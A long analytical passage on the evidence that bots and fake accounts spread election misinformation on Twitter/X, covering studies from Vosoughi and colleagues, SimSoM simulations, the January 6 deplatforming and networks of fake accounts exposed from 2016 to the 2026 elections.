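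Paulheim's team had planned to study hate speech and whether platforms removed it. The team changed its subject because Twitter closed off the data, and it used the posts it had already downloaded. Paulheim said in 2025 that his group could no longer afford to study X in real time. Repeating the voter panel would be even harder because it would require profile names and locations for millions of accounts, as well as months of their posts.

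## Do bots make people share more?

Most of the evidence so far concerns who posted unreliable links. But a bot can post a link that nobody reads, or one that thousands of people would have shared anyway. To show that a link spread because of a bot, researchers would have to know how many people would have shared it without the bot.

### Three explanations for one pattern

Suppose a dozen bots post an article at 9:00, and 3,000 people have shared it by noon. The bots may have made the article more visible by showing it to their followers or raising its public retweet count. But some bots retweet whatever is gaining attention, and if they react within seconds, they will share the article before most people do, even though they are responding to its popularity. Or something outside Twitter, such as a television debate, may have separately prompted the bots and the people to share it.

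The early burst of activity by likely bots that Shao and colleagues found in the 2016 data fits all three explanations. Exact timing helps a little in telling them apart. If bots posted an article before any person did, they weren't copying people, though bots and people could still have reacted to the same event.

An experiment would provide better evidence. Researchers could take 200 similar articles, pick 100 at random for bots to post, and compare how often people shared the articles in each group. They would need to count all human shares, not just retweets of the bots, because some people who retweeted a bot would otherwise have shared the article from the site itself.

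Researchers can't ethically spread false news during an election to see what happens. Instead, they have deleted bots from old data, run bots that post harmless messages, simulated whole platforms, and studied what happened when Twitter removed accounts.

### Rumours with and without bots

*The spread of true and false news online* (Vosoughi, Roy and Aral, 2018) is the best-known study that deleted bots from old data. It compared true and false rumours in about 126,000 cascades from 2006 to 2016, involving about 3 million people. A cascade is one original post and all its retweets. Politics was the largest topic, with about 45,000 cascades. Six fact-checking organisations had ruled on the claims, which appeared in text and photos as well as links. The study is therefore about false claims rather than unreliable sites.

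False rumours spread further. The top 1% of false cascades involved between 1,000 and 100,000 people, while true ones rarely involved more than 1,000.

To test whether bots made false rumours spread further than true ones, Vosoughi and colleagues scored the accounts with an early version of Botometer and classed those at 0.5 or above as bots. Bots made up 14% of the accounts that spread false rumours and 10% of those that spread true ones. False rumours still spread further after the team removed these accounts. The result held in a stricter test that also removed every cascade a bot had started, including the human retweets, and in another that used a different detector. Vosoughi and colleagues conclude that bots accelerated true and false news at the same rate, so people must be the reason false news spreads further.

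The phrase "the same rate" needs some care because deleting the bots reduced the average *logarithm* of cascade size, rather than the average size itself, by 26% for false rumours and 24% for true ones. Researchers often use logarithms when a few huge cascades would dominate an ordinary average. The supplement appears to use base 10, and converting its averages back gives a typical cascade size (the geometric mean). These typical sizes are small because most posts got no retweets.

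| What the team deleted | Typical false cascade | Typical true cascade | False divided by true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.62 | 1.76 | 1.49 |
| Accounts scoring 0.5 or more | 2.06 | 1.53 | 1.34 |
| The same accounts and every cascade they started | 1.73 | 1.40 | 1.23 |
| Accounts scoring 0.4 or more (27% of accounts) | 1.49 | 1.37 | 1.09 |
| Accounts scoring 0.3 or more (54% of accounts) | 1.38 | 1.31 | 1.05 |

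The typical false cascade was 49% larger than the typical true one when every account was included. The difference fell to 34% without the likely bots, and to 23% without the cascades they had started. By this measure, bots helped false rumours more than true ones. The supplement also reports that the spread of false rumours fell by 19% on average under the harsher test, compared with 11% for true ones.

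Some of the narrowing would probably have happened whichever accounts the team deleted. A cascade can't be smaller than one post, so all cascades shrink towards the same size as more accounts are removed. Deleting an equal number of accounts at random would show how much this effect contributed, but the supplement doesn't include that comparison. Removing the accounts flagged by the second detector also narrowed the gap in the length of retweet chains less than removing those flagged by the first. The finding that false rumours spread further than true ones even without the detected bots seems solid, but the finding that bots helped true and false rumours equally is much less so.

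Bots could greatly increase the spread of false news even if they boosted true news equally. If bots doubled the spread of every rumour, the ratio of false to true news would stay the same, but twice as much false news would circulate. Vosoughi and colleagues explain why false news spreads more than true news, which is a different question from how much false news would remain without bots.

According to Mother Jones' *Twitter Users Spread Fake News Farther and Faster Than the Truth* (2018), Roy was "somewhat surprised" that bots didn't play a leading role. In the same article, Filippo Menczer, who helped build Botometer and co-wrote the 2016 study with Shao, cautions against underestimating bots.

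### Bots in the middle of the chain

Menczer's group later made the more specific objection that removing fake accounts as the originators of posts may still miss their role in amplifying other people's posts (Truong, Lou and colleagues, 2024, *Quantifying the vulnerabilities of the online public square to adversarial manipulation tactics*).

Vosoughi and colleagues partly accounted for amplifiers by deleting the bots' retweets as well as their original posts. But, as in Shao and colleagues' network test, they still counted retweets by people who had found a story through a bot's retweet. They could have deleted these too, because they had used follower lists to work out the likely path of each retweet, but they report deleting human retweets only where a bot had started the cascade.

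The two ways of counting give a rough range for the bots' effect. Deleting only a bot's own posts assumes that it influenced nobody. Also deleting every later post in the chain assumes that none of the people who shared the story after the bot would have found it elsewhere. The real effect is probably somewhere in between, but we can't tell where from old data.

### Bots built for an experiment

Researchers can avoid this problem by running the bots themselves. For *Evidence of Complex Contagion of Information in Social Media* (2017), Mønsted and colleagues had teams of students at the Technical University of Denmark build a network of Twitter bots that attracted many human followers. The bots introduced new hashtags, and the researchers tracked who adopted them. Many people followed more than one bot, so the team could compare people who had seen a hashtag from one source with those who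 had seen it from several.

In the simplest model of spreading, each exposure has the same independent chance *p* of persuading someone, so the chance after *k* exposures is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each exposure independently has a 2% chance of getting someone to share something, the chance is about 4% after two exposures and 8% after four. In a "complex contagion", exposures from several different sources have more effect than this, perhaps because people trust something more when it seems to come from many sources. *Complex Contagions* (2017), a review of research on the subject, reports that bots got people to use new hashtags, and that people were much more likely to use one after seeing several bots and users do so.

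This is good evidence that bots can start something that people then repeat. The hashtags were new, so the bots could not have been following a trend. The result about several sources is also worrying, because one operator can run twenty accounts that look like twenty independent people. That result is less certain, though, because people chose which bots to follow, and someone who follows five unknown accounts may also be unusually willing to try a new hashtag.

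The experiment is weaker evidence about election news. People risk nothing by repeating a harmless hashtag, but sharing a story about a candidate reveals something about their politics to friends and colleagues, which could make them more careful about sharing or more eager to do it. An election story also usually reaches people through many other sources, including the site that published it and the politicians who like it. A bot that adds one more source has less potential to increase sharing than a bot that introduces something nobody has seen.

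### Simulated platforms

In a simulation, researchers can run the same platform with and without fake accounts. Truong and colleagues built SimSoM, a simplified social network with 10,006 ordinary agents. They took the connections between the agents from real Twitter accounts that had shared news in June 2017, including at least one link to a low-quality source. They then added about 500 "bad actors". These may represent bots, people running fake accounts or cyborgs, so the results concern fake accounts in general rather than bots specifically.

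At each step, an agent either writes a new message or reshares one from its feed, with equal probability. The feed holds the 15 most recent messages from the accounts the agent follows. The chance of resharing message *m* is

P(m) = a(m) × e(m) × r(m) / (the sum of the same product for every message in the feed)

Here *a* is the message's appeal, *e* is the number of times the agent's friends have shared it, and *r* is its recency, which falls over time. If two messages are equally recent, one with an appeal of 0.2 that friends have shared three times is as likely to be chosen as one with an appeal of 0.6 that they have shared once. If a bad actor then shares the less appealing message until its share count reaches 30, it becomes ten times as likely to be chosen as the other.

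Every message also has a quality between 0 and 1, which the agents can't see. Ordinary agents' messages average about 0.9, while bad actors' messages are always 0. Truong and colleagues measured the average quality of ordinary agents' feeds, relative to a network without bad actors, and tested three tactics. In infiltration, bad actors get more agents to follow them. In flooding, they share each message many times. In deception, they make their messages as appealing as possible.

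| Tactic at its strongest tested setting | Remaining quality |
|---|---|
| Infiltration: each agent has a 10% chance of following each bad actor | Less than half |
| Flooding: bad actors share each message 64 times | Less than 70% |
| Deception: every bad-actor message has maximum appeal | About 70% |
| Infiltration with either flooding or deception | 40% |
| All three | 30% |

Some of this follows directly from the model's assumptions. Ordinary agents' messages have about the same average quality regardless of their appeal, so the remaining quality is roughly the share of the feed that ordinary agents wrote. Bad actors post only worthless content and never reshare anyone else's, so any success they have must lower quality. The model largely leaves out the fact that real people write and share plenty of unreliable material without help.

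The ranking of tactics is more informative, but it depends on the settings. With about 500 bad actors and a 10% chance of following each, the typical agent follows about 50 of them, alongside about 180 ordinary accounts. The tests of flooding and deception alone used a 1% chance, or about five bad actors per agent. In the 2020 voter panel, by comparison, unreliable sites accounted for less than 2% of the political news links in the average person's feed. The most damaging simulations therefore describe a platform far worse than Twitter seems to have been for most voters.

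Bad actors did more damage when they attracted followers at random than when they targeted popular accounts. Targeting filled the popular accounts' feeds with junk messages that competed with one another, and it left most other agents relatively unaffected. Damage here is an average over the whole network, so an operator who only wanted to reach undecided voters in one state would measure success differently.

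The model's results depend heavily on its set-up, as an earlier version shows. *Manipulating the Online Marketplace of Ideas* (Lou, Flammini and Menczer, 2019) used an artificial network and assumed that people's own messages were appealing in proportion to their quality. Quality fell abruptly once people followed about 1% of the bots, and beyond that point it hardly mattered how deceptive the bots' messages were. In the 2024 version, the feeds kept about 70% of their quality at the same 1%, even when every bad-actor message had maximum appeal.

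Lou and colleagues' model also reproduced a pattern in the 2016 data, in which human posts of an article increased faster than bot posts. So amplification by bots could produce the pattern, but this doesn't rule out the other explanations, because they did not simulate bots that follow trends or react to outside events.

### Agents that use language models

SimSoM's agents choose messages by formula, without reading them, and Truong and colleagues mention language models as a way to make agents behave more realistically. Puelma Touzel, Sarangi and colleagues (2024), in *A Simulation System Towards Solving Societal-Scale Manipulation*, connected simulated people to a server running Mastodon, a Twitter-like network, and tracked their political positions. In their demonstration, partisan manipulation of the agents could change the result of a simulated election. The system is useful for testing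 possible defences, but the example was tailored to demonstrate it, and real voters may react differently from the agents.

More recent work has mostly described the danger rather than measured it. In *The Role of AI Agents for Online Information Disorders*, Pierri (2025) warns that agents built on language models could spread convincing falsehoods during elections. The Max Planck Society's *AI “swarms” could quietly threaten democracy* argues that swarms of AI personas could create "synthetic consensus", the illusion that everyone is saying the same thing. This is plausible if people respond more strongly to several sources, as in the Danish experiment. A test would have to measure whether people share a claim more after seeing it from a swarm than after seeing it from one account.

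### What happened when Twitter removed 70,000 accounts

After the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, Twitter removed about 70,000 accounts that had spread misinformation, as well as Donald Trump's. *Post-January 6th deplatforming reduced the reach of misinformation on Twitter* (McCabe, Ferrari and colleagues, 2024) studied the effect of this change, which was closer to an experiment, using a panel of more than 500,000 active users. It found that misinformation declined, both because the removed users could no longer post it and because people who had followed them shared less of it.

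The drop in sharing among followers is the most relevant result, because it suggests that some accounts do make other people share more. Part of the drop happened because nobody can retweet an account that no longer exists. But if the followers had found the same material elsewhere, their sharing would have fallen much less.

McCabe and colleagues say they can't identify the size of the effect, because the removal coincided with the events around 6 January. The election dispute was ending, Trump was about to leave office, and some people who had shared misinformation left Twitter on their own. Any of these could have reduced sharing even if Twitter had suspended no one.

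The removal that McCabe and colleagues studied also mainly silenced people, not bots. Their panel appears to be the same kind as the voter panel used to study supersharers. About 410 of the 2,107 supersharers lost their accounts that January, and the earlier checks had found little automation among them. The result shows that removing very active sharers can reduce what others share, but removing a bot with few human followers might have no such effect.

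The effects may also have been uneven. *Explaining Twitter’s inability to effectively moderate content during the COVID-19 pandemic* covers vaccine content from a community of right-wing American leaders that had included Trump's account. After the removal, the odds were 86% lower than earlier data predicted (an odds ratio of 0.14), but the odds ratio was 0.36 during a later period. According to the study, looking at this community in isolation can make the policy seem more successful than it was. Removed users may also move to less regulated platforms, as noted in *Post-January 6 deplatforming shows long-term effects on ideological polarization among Twitter users*, so less misinformation on Twitter doesn't necessarily mean less overall.

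### Who saw the Russian accounts' posts

Even if fake accounts get people to share more, their posts may not change anybody's mind. Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) tested this for the 2016 US election in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*. The Internet Research Agency, an organisation linked to the Russian government, ran accounts posing as Americans. The study relies on Twitter's list of these accounts and doesn't separate automated accounts from those run by hand.

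The polling company YouGov surveyed 1,496 American Twitter users in April 2016 and again just before the election, and asked afterwards how they had voted. Eady and colleagues collected all 1.2 billion posts from the accounts these people followed and looked for posts by the Russian accounts. This measures what could have appeared in a person's feed, whether or not the person read it.

Most people saw the Russian posts because an ordinary account they followed had retweeted them. By election day, retweets made up 75% to 80% of exposures. This doesn't show whether the people who retweeted these posts would have retweeted similar messages from real Americans if the Russian posts hadn't existed.

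About 63% of the respondents could have seen at least one Russian post, which would mean 32 million people nationally. But 1% of respondents accounted for 70% of the exposures, and strong Republicans saw about nine times as many Russian posts as Democrats or independents. In the last month of the campaign, respondents' feeds contained an average of four Russian posts a day, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians.

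Eady and colleagues then compared each person's views before and after the campaign on eight issues, such as the border wall with Mexico. They also measured changes in ideology and in how far apart each person thought the candidates were. Exposure to Russian posts had no meaningful relationship with any of these changes. For 17 of the 18 outcomes, the researchers could rule out a relationship larger than 0.2 standard deviations, which is usually considered small.

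The study found no relationship with voting either. The estimated change in support for Trump was −0.18 percentage points, with a 90% interval from −1.15 to 0.78. All the respondents used Twitter, but only about 21% of American adults did. If the posts affected nobody else, even a shift of 0.78 points among users would be about 0.16 points among all voters, compared with Trump's margin of 0.77 points in Wisconsin.

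These estimates rest on few people, because about 15 of the 1,496 respondents (1 per cent) received most of the Russian posts. Exposure to the posts was also not random. Strong Republicans were more likely both to see them and to support Trump already, and comparing each person's answers with their earlier ones removes only part of that problem. Eady and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not prove causation. They also suggest that the campaign's largest effect may have been to convince Americans that it had worked.

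## What exposed networks of fake accounts show

Eady and colleagues could study the Russian accounts only because Twitter had already identified them and published a list. Lists like this come from investigators, who start with a few suspicious accounts and try to prove that they belong together. Researchers estimating how common bots are start instead with a population, such as all posts with an election hashtag, and sort the accounts in it.

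The proof usually consists of details that unrelated people are unlikely to share by chance, such as a biography copied word for word, a batch of accounts opened on the same day, or several websites registered by one customer. The platform can also compare phone numbers, devices and login addresses, which outsiders can't see. Each match can help identify more accounts.

Investigators can be far more certain that a network existed than a bot score would allow, but they can't establish what share of the traffic it produced. A team that finds 500 fake accounts doesn't know whether it has missed 100 or 60,000, and it hasn't examined everyone else's posts. More networks may come to light in one election than in the last only because more people were looking.

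### The Internet Research Agency

The Internet Research Agency, whose posts Eady and colleagues traced, was a company in St Petersburg with hundreds of employees. According to the indictment US prosecutors filed in February 2018, staff worked day and night shifts to post at the right hours for American time zones. One of their accounts, @TEN_GOP, posed as the Tennessee Republican Party and gained more than 100,000 followers.

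According to special counsel Robert Mueller's 2019 report on Russian interference, employees ran these personas themselves, and the agency used a separate network of automated accounts to amplify existing posts. Twitter linked 3,814 accounts to the agency. They posted about 176,000 times in the ten weeks before the vote, and about 8% of those posts concerned the election.

It was therefore wrong to call the agency's best-known accounts "Russian bots." People wrote the posts on @TEN_GOP, for example, so even a perfect bot detector would have classified it as human.

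Twitter also looked for automated accounts with any connection to Russia. Its acting general counsel, Sean Edgett, told a Senate subcommittee in October 2017 that 36,746 such accounts had posted about the election. Their 1.4 million posts made up 0.74% of all election posts and received 0.33% of the views. Twitter counted an account if it showed even one sign of a connection, such as a single login from Russia or Cyrillic letters in its name, so the count probably included many accounts with no link to the Russian state. Only Twitter could have calculated these shares, because nobody else had data on all the posts and views.

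Some operators still pay people instead of using software. Before Moldova's parliamentary election in September 2025, an operation with ties to Moscow reportedly paid "activists" to create inauthentic accounts and spread false stories, according to DFRLab's *Paid to post* (2025). Payments and recruitment messages would be better evidence of such accounts than posting times, so reporters who call them bots give the wrong idea of how to find them.

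### Replies written by language models

Software can now do some of the work of the agency's writers. In 2024 *Digital Yard Signs*, a report from Clemson University's Media Forensics Hub, exposed at least 686 accounts on X that used language models to write about American politics, mostly in replies to other users. The accounts supported Donald Trump and Republican candidates in several Senate races, and had posted more than 130,000 times that year.

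The average account had posted about 190 times over several months, so the rule of 50 posts a day would have missed it. As with fox8, the researchers could count only the accounts they had linked to the network, and they might have missed a more careful operator entirely.

### From the Netherlands to Hungary and Sweden

The accounts in a more recent network wrote little. The Dutch broadcaster RTL Nieuws and Trollrensics, a consultancy that investigates fake accounts, mapped who had retweeted popular posts about the Dutch election of 29 October 2025. They identified more than 550 fake accounts, at least 225 of them traceable to Nigeria. *Persistent Infrastructure and Cross-Border Influence Operations Targeting European Elections on X* (Voltsichina and van der Noordaa, 2026) describes what the accounts did in the Netherlands and afterwards. Van der Noordaa works for Trollrensics and Voltsichina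 for Alliance4Europe, a non-profit organisation.

The 550 accounts produced over 23,000 posts, about 42 each, and the vast majority were retweets of Dutch political content. Some accounts made dozens of retweets within minutes. The far-right party Forum for Democracy received the most support, followed by Geert Wilders and his party, the PVV. Some profiles had first names that don't exist in Dutch. Others used the names of celebrities, including the speed skater Jutta Leerdam, and dozens copied one woman's profile. Accounts changed their names and pictures while the investigators were watching.

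The accounts also followed small, anonymous users who posted polarising material very often. RTL found 161 accounts with mostly fake followers. Voltsichina and van der Noordaa think the aim was to influence X's recommendation system, which uses data on who follows whom. If a user suddenly gains 500 followers, the system may count the user as popular and show their posts to more people.

In late March 2026, shortly before Hungary's election, Trollrensics noticed that some of the same accounts, including several copies of the woman's profile, were following Hungarian users who supported Viktor Orbán or Russia. The team collected the followers of 21 Hungarian accounts and looked up the location X lists for each follower.

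| Location given by X | Followers of the 21 Hungarian accounts |
|---|---|
| Nigeria | 1,040 |
| Benin, Ghana, Gambia and Ivory Coast | 173 |
| "Africa", no country given | 222 |
| Vietnam | 98 |
| Hong Kong | 79 |
| Other places in Asia | 158 |
| Total | 1,770 |

In Hungary, the network mainly followed other accounts and retweeted little. Many of its accounts followed several thousand others but had posted only a few times or never.

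By September 2026 the investigators had found 8,505 accounts in Benin that fitted the network's pattern and were active around the Swedish election, according to InternetUA's *Напередодні виборів у Швеції виявили мережу ботів* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of their report. Most followed only, or almost only, Swedish users. Trollrensics' software had first recorded some of them in 2024, so the operators had not built the whole network for this vote. Nordlund (2026) reports in *Tusentals trollkonton i Afrika försöker påverka valet* that they mostly followed right-leaning Swedes but sometimes left-leaning ones.

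Hartholt (2026) explains in *Nepaccounts Nederlandse verkiezingen duiken op bij buitenlandse stembusgangen* that an operator can reuse a fake account in another country by changing only its username, picture and biography. Two of the accounts have already begun to follow Serbian users, and Serbia is due to vote in 2027, but two accounts are very thin evidence of a campaign there.

Alliance4Europe says that X restricted, suspended or removed less than 1% of the accounts that investigators had reported earlier. If those were the original 550 accounts, X acted against five at most. In April, Voltsichina and van der Noordaa wrote that X had suspended "a portion" of the Dutch accounts, so either that portion was tiny or the later percentage covers a larger group.

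### How much of it is one network?

The best evidence of common control comes from Hong Kong, where 20 of the 79 followers had the same biography, an English sentence about the gods that ended with a Chinese full stop. None of the 20 had posted, and each followed between 1,400 and 3,900 accounts. All were created between March and September 2025, some on the same day. These similarities are hard to explain unless one person or program made all 20 accounts.

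The evidence for the other followers is weaker. Voltsichina and van der Noordaa describe all 1,770 followers in the table as automated, but the table sorts accounts only by location, so it would include a Hungarian working in Singapore. Many accounts in Vietnam had English names followed by a string of digits, which the two investigators call a clear sign of mass production. But X gives such usernames to ordinary people too, and Elmas found them only slightly more often among suspected bots.

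Most of the Nigerian followers impersonated famous people. Dozens posed as Elon Musk, more than a dozen as his mother, and several as rock musicians. Fraudsters also pose as celebrities and follow strangers in bulk, hoping that some will reply and eventually send money. In Sweden, according to Hartholt, some accounts used stolen photographs of elderly women in hospital beds, which would suit a begging scam at least as well as a political campaign. Fraud doesn't explain as easily why the accounts chose polarising users, though such users may be easy to find and quick to follow back. The same accounts could also be used for both fraud and political campaigning.

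One of the 21 Hungarian accounts had 6,462 followers, and about half of them looked like American supporters of Trump. Only 744 of the followers were identifiable as Hungarian. Voltsichina and van der Noordaa think the American profiles were probably part of the Nigerian network. They may be right, but some real Trump supporters admire Orbán, and political users often follow each other in large groups to raise their follower counts.

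The two investigators also point out that 3,701 of the 22,082 followers (16.8%) followed at least two of the 21 accounts. They accept that people with the same politics naturally follow some of the same accounts. Most of the overlap could be natural, because only 172 of the 3,701 had a known location in the West African and Asian countries the investigators list, though many locations were missing. Comparing these accounts with 21 of similar size that supported the Hungarian opposition would show how much overlap to expect.

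Van der Noordaa thinks the whole "army" has at least 80,000 accounts, and says that his team ran out of time after finding about 8,500. One way to test such an estimate is to let two teams search independently. If one finds 2,000 accounts, the other finds 3,000, and 300 are on both lists, the estimated total is

2,000 × 3,000 / 300 = 20,000

The method assumes that each account is equally easy to find. If both teams start from the same conspicuous accounts, their lists will overlap too much and the estimate will be too low.

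Finding the fake accounts also doesn't prove that their following other accounts had any effect. The 2026 report on Hungary explains how X's recommendations could be manipulated but doesn't measure whether real users saw more posts from the 21 accounts that gained fake followers. Researchers could compare views of those posts before and after the fake followers arrived, and do the same for similar accounts that gained none. They would have to exclude views by the fake followers.

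Trollrensics had earlier concluded "with absolute certainty" that a large coordinated network was influencing public discourse in Germany and France around the 2024 European elections (quoted in Euronews, 2024). The network promoted the far right, and the Dutch Socialist and Democratic delegation had commissioned the work. The delegation's interest doesn't make the finding wrong, but even certainty that the accounts were coordinated would not show that anyone listened to them.

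### The 2026 US midterms

In October 2026 Bloomberg reported that Russian operators were using bots to inflate the view counts of fabricated posts on X about celebrities and Democratic candidates (main findings quoted in Political Wire, *Russian Bots Manipulate View Counts On Fake Videos*, 2026). AI-generated clips showed Robert De Niro, Julia Roberts and Cher attacking Democrats, and others accused individual candidates of corruption.

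A bot that only opens a video leaves no post, reply or retweet for a researcher to collect. It also makes the public view count a poor measure of how many people saw a post. If bots supply 900,000 of a clip's million views, the total is ten times the number of human views. Journalists may also write about the clip because its count is high, which would bring it real viewers.

Other fake accounts posed as US voters on X and questioned the integrity of American elections, according to ABC News' *Graphika finds China-linked Spamouflage accounts posing as US voters on X* (2026). Graphika, a New York company that tracks online networks, linked them to Spamouflage, a long-running campaign that it thinks probably comes from China. Four accounts with a history in the campaign amplified personas in the style of Trump's MAGA movement. China's embassy in Washington denied any interference.

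Graphika also found an account with more than 200,000 followers that called itself a Philippine culture blog but posted pro-China and divisive American material. Graphika could not tell whether somebody had hijacked the account or the original owner had sold it or lost control of it. The followers may well have been real people who wanted to read about the Philippines.

Darren Linvill, who co-directs Clemson's Media Forensics Hub, sees "no chance" that Spamouflage sways any real political conversation, because it is so bad at imitating Americans. He thinks it has been more effective at harassing members of the Chinese diaspora, a harm that would not appear in a count of election posts.

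X made the largest announcement of the year. Nitzberg's *X reveals foreign adversary behind fake accounts disseminating anti-data center messaging* (2026) reported in August that the company had uncovered a bot farm of 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts. X thought only 200 of them (0.1%) were posting in ways that could manipulate the American debate about AI and energy. TechSpot's *X says China used hundreds of bot accounts to amplify fears* (2026) quotes X calling this "a legitimate debate" and notes that many Americans already shared the fears. TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm* adds that the accounts posted to thousands of followers.

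However, an account's followers do not necessarily read its posts. Stan (2026) reported in *X's Chinese data centre bots had almost no audience* that a Clemson researcher checked the accounts X had blamed and found that most had received no engagement.

### A quarter of the replies in Georgia?

WSB-TV's *This political season, when you scroll down social media* (2026) describes a study of the Georgia governor's race by Cyabra, a company that sells fake-account detection. Cyabra reported that in some periods, including the week of a debate, as many as one in four replies on X came from accounts it classified as inauthentic. Hundreds of accounts also showed signs of coordination, such as posting within seconds of each other, and the replies attacked both candidates.

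The figure is a maximum for certain periods, so the average for the campaign must be lower. It also counts replies rather than accounts, and people, rather than bots, may run the "inauthentic" accounts. It therefore doesn't show that a quarter of Georgia's voters online are bots.

Even the narrower claim depends on how often Cyabra mislabels very active people. Suppose 1,000 real users reply to posts about the race, and a detector wrongly flags 30 of them as fake. If those 30 write ten replies each and the others write one, the flagged accounts produce 300 of the 1,270 replies, or 24%, even though every account is real.

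Cyabra may be right, but to check its finding, outsiders would first need the list of flagged accounts and the total number of replies. They could examine a random sample of the flagged accounts by hand and run the detector on Georgians whose identity they already knew. Hundreds of accounts replying within seconds would be fairly strong evidence of coordination if the same groups did so repeatedly, but in debate week many people react to the same remark at once.

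### A Russian campaign that spread through people

Clemson researchers measured an exposed campaign's share of a conversation. They studied Storm-1516, a Russian operation that invents stories and gets influencers to spread them. Linvill and his co-director, Patrick Warren, explain their method in *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*, an interview with Jackson and Hendrix (2026).

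They chose 11 false stories from 2023 to 2025 about luxuries that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, or his wife had supposedly bought. Each story contained a word that almost nobody had used about him before, such as "Cartier" or "yacht". The researchers needed only two numbers from X, the posts that mentioned Zelenskyy and the posts that mentioned both him and the unusual word:

story's share = posts with both words / all posts about Zelenskyy

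If 100,000 posts mention Zelenskyy in a week and 8,000 of them also mention Cartier, the story's share is 8%. The researchers found that this share was close to zero in the several weeks before each story appeared. In the week afterwards, the 11 stories averaged about 8% of all posts about Zelenskyy.

That is a large share for an invented story, though the 11 stories were well documented and may have been more successful than most. A simple word count would also include posts by people debunking or mocking a story. Linvill says paid influencers introduced the stories and real people then repeated them, often without knowing where they came from, so the 8% is not a share of bots. The study is about a foreign president rather than an election, but its method would work for any false story about a candidate that contains an unusual enough word.

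Linvill thinks these campaigns aim to change what people talk about, not what they believe. Eady and colleagues found that voters' opinions hardly moved, but if Linvill is right, that would not mean this kind of campaign had failed. Politicians might still respond to what they think the public is discussing.

### What a count of links misses

The accounts exposed since 2024 mostly supplied followers, views, replies and videos. Few seem to have existed mainly to post news links. In the older studies, researchers began by collecting posts that contained a link, so they would have missed most of these accounts.

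Suppose 500 fake accounts follow a Swedish user and X's system then recommends her posts to 50,000 more people. One of those posts links to an unreliable news site. A researcher who counts links will correctly record one post by a human and none by a bot, and will conclude that automation played no part, even though the fake followers helped the post spread.

X has also given operators less reason to post links. Musk wrote in October 2023 that links got less attention on X because its algorithm was optimised for time spent on the site, and people who click a link leave. In October 2025 Nikita Bier, X's head of product, said instead that the browser window covered the post, so readers forgot to like it or reply, and that X was testing a new way to open links. Neither man said how much a link reduces a post's reach, and X's ranking changes often. X charges more to publish links through its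 API, which is another reason to avoid them.

Some users put the link in a reply to their own post. Researchers will find it if they collect every post with a link, but not if they collect only original posts. A search for links will also miss posts that contain only a video or a screenshot.

Operators may not need fake accounts to spread their content. Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency warned before the 2026 election that material made with generative AI can reach many people without botnets or coordinated networks. In that case, automation would help make the content, but people would do all the sharing.

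### From a fake account to the person who paid for it

Investigators need different evidence to prove that accounts act together, to identify who runs them, and to identify the operator's client, so they can complete one step without the next. The table applies these three steps to the network that Trollrensics and Alliance4Europe traced.

| Question | Evidence that could settle it | What investigators know about this network |
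|---|---|---|
| Do the accounts belong together? | Copied profiles, batches of registrations, shared and unusual targets | Very likely for some groups, less certain for all 8,505 |
| Does software run them? | Login and device records, the program itself | Plausible from the bulk following, but not proven |
| Who operates them? | Phone numbers, payments, testimony from staff | Likely countries, but not who runs them |
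| Who is the client? | Contracts, bank transfers, leaked messages | Unknown |
| What does the client want? | Instructions to the operator | Inferred from whom the accounts follow |

The Swedish report warns that an account's location in Benin or Nigeria does not mean that those countries' governments are behind it. In its view, the evidence points to "guns for hire", a commercial service open to anyone who wants to amplify something. Van der Noordaa goes further in Nordlund's article and says the money is probably Russian. The Dutch intelligence service, the AIVD, said it had no evidence of a large state-sponsored campaign aimed at the Netherlands.

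The main evidence for a Russian client is that Russian actors have used West African troll farms before and that the accounts favoured politicians friendly to Russia. But those politicians also have supporters at home who could hire the same service. *Four general elections four information battlegrounds*, from the European Digital Media Observatory, a network of fact-checkers and researchers, describes both Russian operations and domestic networks of fake profiles closely aligned with the government's interests in Hungary's 2026 election. When several operators support the same side, knowing who benefits gives little evidence of who paid for any one of them.

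Labels in press reports often don't show whether anyone has identified a network's operators. The Insider, a Russian investigative outlet, calls the bot network Matryoshka "Kremlin-linked". The network spreads fake videos made to look like Western media reports, and in 2026 it targeted Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson. Alliance4Europe's *Illegal Russian influence operation continues to go unimpeded on X* calls it Russian in the title but states that its operators' identities remain unknown. Both can be true if "Russian" refers to whose interests the operation serves, but a reader could easily think that someone had traced the accounts to Russia.

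In the case of the Internet Research Agency, US prosecutors had internal communications, including an employee's message to a relative that "the FBI busted our activity (not a joke)". They also named the businessman who financed the company, Yevgeny Prigozhin, who said publicly in 2023 that he had founded it. The prosecutors' evidence came from a criminal investigation, and analyzing public posts could not have replaced it.

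Intent is the hardest thing to establish, even when the operator is known. Someone who sells followers, for example, may not care who wins the election. Accounts that attack both candidates, as in Georgia, might be run for two rival clients, for one client who wants to cause division, or by a company testing its software. The Psychological Defence Agency describes botnets in which one part supports an issue and another opposes it, so contradictory messages don't rule out a single operator. Cyabra did not determine who ran the Georgian accounts, where they were or why they attacked both sides.
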